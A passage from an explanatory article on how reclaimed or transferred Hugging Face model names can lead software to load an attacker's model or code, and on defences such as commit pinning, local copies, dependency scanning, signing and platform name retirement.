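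When someone reclaims the name, a pinned program stops working instead of loading the wrong model. This is much safer, but engineers still have to respond correctly. In the transfer story, the hospital's service runs without interruption until June, when the software reports that the pinned version is missing, even though the repository exists. A hurried engineer might assume that DentalAI had cleaned up the repository's history, copy the newest hash from the model's page, and pin the stranger's model.

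Pinning also holds back genuine updates, so somebody has to test each new version and change the hash.

### What a pin can miss

A revision applies only to the call that contains it. Programs often load a model, a tokenizer (which converts text into numbers the model can use) and perhaps a dataset in separate calls, so each call needs its own hash.

Code kept in a second repository is easier to overlook. A model's configuration file can name another repository as the source of its Python code. The revision argument then fixes the weights and configuration, but the library takes the latest version of the code unless the developer also sets code_revision. If the owner of the second repository deletes their account and a stranger takes the name, a program that loads a pinned model could still run the stranger's code when trust_remote_code is on.

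Setting code_revision doesn't always work either. In *code_revision problem with ST*, a user wanted to pin the separate code behind the text-embedding model jina-embeddings-v3, but found that the Sentence Transformers library removed the argument before the model's code could use it.

vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, had a broader version of this problem. The advisory in Corgea's *vLLM's Artifact Pin Decay allows pinned deployments to load unpinned code* lists several places where vLLM ignored the operator's pin. It didn't pass code_revision on when it fetched code from another repository. When an operator asked for a single GGUF file, vLLM downloaded it without any revision. For Kimi-Audio, a speech model, it pinned the main weights but took one component's weights and configuration from the default branch. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-48537 · Pypi · Vllm* (2026)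 dates the advisory to 10 June and gives it a medium severity score of 6.5 out of 10. The developers have fixed the flaw, and the advisory doesn't claim that anyone exploited it.

Customers of a model catalog may not be able to pin a model to a revision. The Vertex AI form shown in Unit 42's post has fields for a Hugging Face model and where to run it, and the post doesn't mention a way to choose a revision there. Customers who can't pin depend on the provider to check that the files haven't changed since it verified them.

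### How many projects pin their models?

Few projects specify which version of a model they use. In *Software Dependencies 2.0*, Yasmin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) studied 401 GitHub projects that had at least 100 stars and used models from Hugging Face or PyTorch Hub for their core functions. Only 47 of them, or 12%, specified a version. Even that figure overstates how many are protected, because it includes projects that specified a tag, which a new owner of the namespace can recreate. The data are also old, since the list of repositories dates from July 2023 and the code from February 2024, about a year and a half before Unit 42's post.

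A stricter count gives a far lower figure. In *Silent Injection*, Hinds and Kammel treated branch and tag names as unsafe and searched the top 50,000 open-source repositories on GitHub. Of the 1,668 that used Hugging Face's libraries, they classified 1,618 as unsafe, 48 as partly safe and only 2 as safe. They also checked datasets and individual files, so a project could pin its main model and still not be classified as safe. The result is undated, but it suggests that consistent pinning is very rare.

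*When AI Models Become Dependencies* (Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues, 2026) has newer data from 4,988 releases of 323 GitHub projects on how projects change their models. Its change counts include version updates for ordinary libraries but not for models, so they can't be used to update the 12% figure.

Hugging Face's own examples may be part of the reason. Its guide to loading models recommends specifying a commit hash "as an extra layer of security" for models with custom code, but its ordinary examples give only the model's name, and developers probably copy those.

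### Keeping a copy

For sensitive or production systems, Saraf and Balassiano recommend scanning and verifying the model's repository, then copying it to local storage, an internal registry or cloud storage. The hospital would download toothfAIry in January, check it, and load it from its own server from then on. The software would no longer look up DentalAI's name, so it wouldn't matter who held that name.

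The following table compares three versions of the hospital's software. In each case the server starts with an empty download cache, the pin is the hash of a genuine commit, and the hospital made its copy while DentalAI still held the name.

| | After DentalAI deletes its account and model | After DentalAI transfers the model to Dentalligence | After a stranger reclaims the name and uploads a model |
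| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unpinned | Nothing loads | Dentalligence's latest version, through the redirect | The stranger's model |
| Pinned to a commit | Nothing loads | The pinned genuine version, through the redirect | Nothing loads, unless the stranger uploaded the original commits, in which case the genuine version loads |
| Local copy | The hospital's genuine copy | The hospital's genuine copy | The hospital's genuine copy |

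Only the local copy reliably keeps the hospital's tool running throughout. A pinned server could also keep working if it already had the right commit in its cache, but a hospital shouldn't rely on a cache that someone may clear at any time.

The model has to be copied before the takeover, since a later copy would preserve the attacker's model. The copy also has to be complete, because a copied configuration file may still point to a second repository for its code, which the program will then fetch from the Hub. If the local folder goes missing, from_pretrained may treat its path as a Hub name, a weakness Checkmarx demonstrated. Setting local_files_only=True stops the library from fetching the missing files from the Hub.

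A company with many developers may prefer an internal registry. JFrog's instructions for its Artifactory product use the environment variable HF_ENDPOINT to direct Hugging Face's download library to the company's server instead of the public Hub, so developers can keep using the same model names. But the registry protects them only if it keeps approved versions instead of fetching the latest files from the Hub on request.

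Someone also has to maintain the copies. If the genuine model's authors publish a version that corrects a flaw, a hospital with its own copy won't receive it automatically.

### Searching for old names

Unit 42's remaining recommendation is to scan code for model references and manage them like any other software dependency. A useful scan has to find every model name, then check whether its author still exists and whether the name redirects to another author.

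Bandit, an open-source security scanner for Python, helps with the first step. Its rule B615, which Hinds and Kammel developed, flags Hugging Face downloads that don't specify a commit hash, including those that use a branch or tag. The rule doesn't check who holds the namespace, so a developer could get the same warning for a model from an active account as for one from a deleted account.

Finding every model name is hard because projects rarely list them all. Yasmin and colleagues found that 59% of the projects they studied mentioned models only in source code, and just 21% listed every model in documentation or configuration files. Some programs take the name from a variable or command-line argument, and the researchers had to trace those by hand. Unit 42 advises searching default arguments, comments and docstrings (the explanatory text inside Python code) as well.

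An installed package can bring in model names its user never chose, and a scan of a company's own repositories would miss them. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, traced 16,977 models that a security database had flagged as unsafe and found references to them in more than 5,000 GitHub repositories and 185 software packages, though the models weren't necessarily orphaned.

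Old model names also tend to stay in a project's code. Banyongrakkul and colleagues recorded 1,426 changes to the models that projects used, of which 89% were additions and 8% removals. Projects dropped ordinary libraries much more often. A single scan therefore isn't enough, because a name that was safe when a developer added it may still be in the code years later.

The main weakness of scanning is that it must happen before the attacker takes over the name. In the deletion story, the hospital has from March to May to notice that DentalAI has gone, and in the transfer story it has from April to June. A monthly scan would probably catch both, but after the takeover the same scan would find nothing wrong. Comparing the current commits with a recorded hash would still reveal the change, but a developer who has recorded the hash could pin the model to it instead.

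### Safer formats and malware scanners

Developers can set use_safetensors=True, which makes loading fail if the model has no safetensors files. But neither this setting nor leaving trust_remote_code off stops an attacker from changing the model's answers. They could publish a version of toothfAIry that misses cavities, and the hospital's software would load it as long as the files were valid safetensors.

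The software that enforces these settings has had flaws. CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (September 2026) reported that the library saved a repository's code before checking whether the user had consented to it. The vulnerability database GCVE records a more serious flaw in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generating and similar models. Before version 0.38.0, Diffusers could run a repository's code even with trust_remote_code off, because the files could change between the check and the loading.

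Malware scanning can catch some hostile files before anyone loads them, and Hugging Face scans every repository. To test how much existing scanners miss, Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, built a tool that runs a model in isolation and monitors what it does. They used it on 145,000 models uploaded to three platforms in spring 2026 and found 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face. Four existing scanners detected 29%, 56%, 80% and 93% of them. PickleScan, which is part of Hugging Face's scanning system, detected 56%.

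These scanners mostly check for a list of dangerous functions, so they can miss harmful code that uses other functions or comes in a format they don't fully support. The comparison favours the researchers' tool, since the 41 models are the ones it found. The tool can also miss code that does nothing harmful during the test. Still, one of the 41 contained a reverse shell and had been on the site for three days, with 108 downloads, before the tool found it.

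For namespace reuse, the larger gap is that a malware scanner examines files but doesn't check who owns the name. If an attacker who takes over the name changes only the weights, there may be no malicious code to find. Warnings on a model's page also don't always reach the people who need them or keep the model out of their code. Nguyen and colleagues found that 22% of the flagged models in their study were used by at least one GitHub project. Many of those models may be harmless, because the database flags risky formats as well as actual attacks.

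### Approved authors and signed models

Some organisations might restrict downloads to a list of approved authors. That would have blocked an imitator such as Open-OSS, whose name resembled OpenAI's. But a list of names does almost nothing against namespace reuse, because the hospital would have approved DentalAI and the stranger now controls that name. The list would have to contain exact commits instead, which amounts to pinning across the whole organisation.

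Cryptographic signing verifies who published a model. The publisher signs the model's files with a private key, and the user's software checks the signature with the matching public key. A stranger who takes over DentalAI's name doesn't get its private key, so they can't sign a tampered model as DentalAI. Unlike a pin, a signature also lets the hospital accept new versions automatically, because the genuine publisher can sign each update.

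Signing works only if the hospital's software knows which key to expect and refuses unsigned files. Otherwise the stranger can upload a model that is unsigned or signed with a new key. If Dentalligence signs later versions with its own key after a transfer, the hospital needs a trustworthy way to learn that the change of key is legitimate.

Signatures protect users only if the code that loads a model checks them, and developers don't seem to do this much in 2026. Nguyen and colleagues looked for recurring patterns in 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories that used flagged models, and none of the patterns they found included verifying a model's origin. However, people who use flagged models may be less careful than average, and a search for common patterns can miss a rare good practice. The study also didn't examine how many publishers sign their models.

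### What only platforms can do

Developers can't stop a stranger from registering an abandoned name or correct every old tutorial, package and catalog that contains it. The platform can solve both problems by refusing to let anyone reuse the model's full name.

GitHub has a rule for container images, the packaged programs that servers run, similar to its rule for popular source-code repositories. When an account changes its name, GitHub permanently retires the old full name of any public image with more than 5,000 downloads.

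Permanently retiring a name can lock out its legitimate owner. XuHandsome, in *After the acount username changed, The repository [name] has been retired*, described renaming one of their two GitHub accounts and giving its old name to the other. GitHub then refused to let them recreate their repository under that name. Another user suggested asking GitHub for an exception but warned that it might not agree.

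Retiring whole account names would do much more harm. Someone could register a company's name before the company did, then delete the account, and the company could never use the name. A squatter who still holds a name can at least hand it over. A popularity threshold for retirement limits the damage, although a determined squatter might be able to inflate the download count.

Retiring only the combination of author and model, as GitHub does, avoids most of this. A platform could also make an exception for the original owner, but its staff would have to verify the owner's identity, and an attacker would have a good reason to impersonate the owner.
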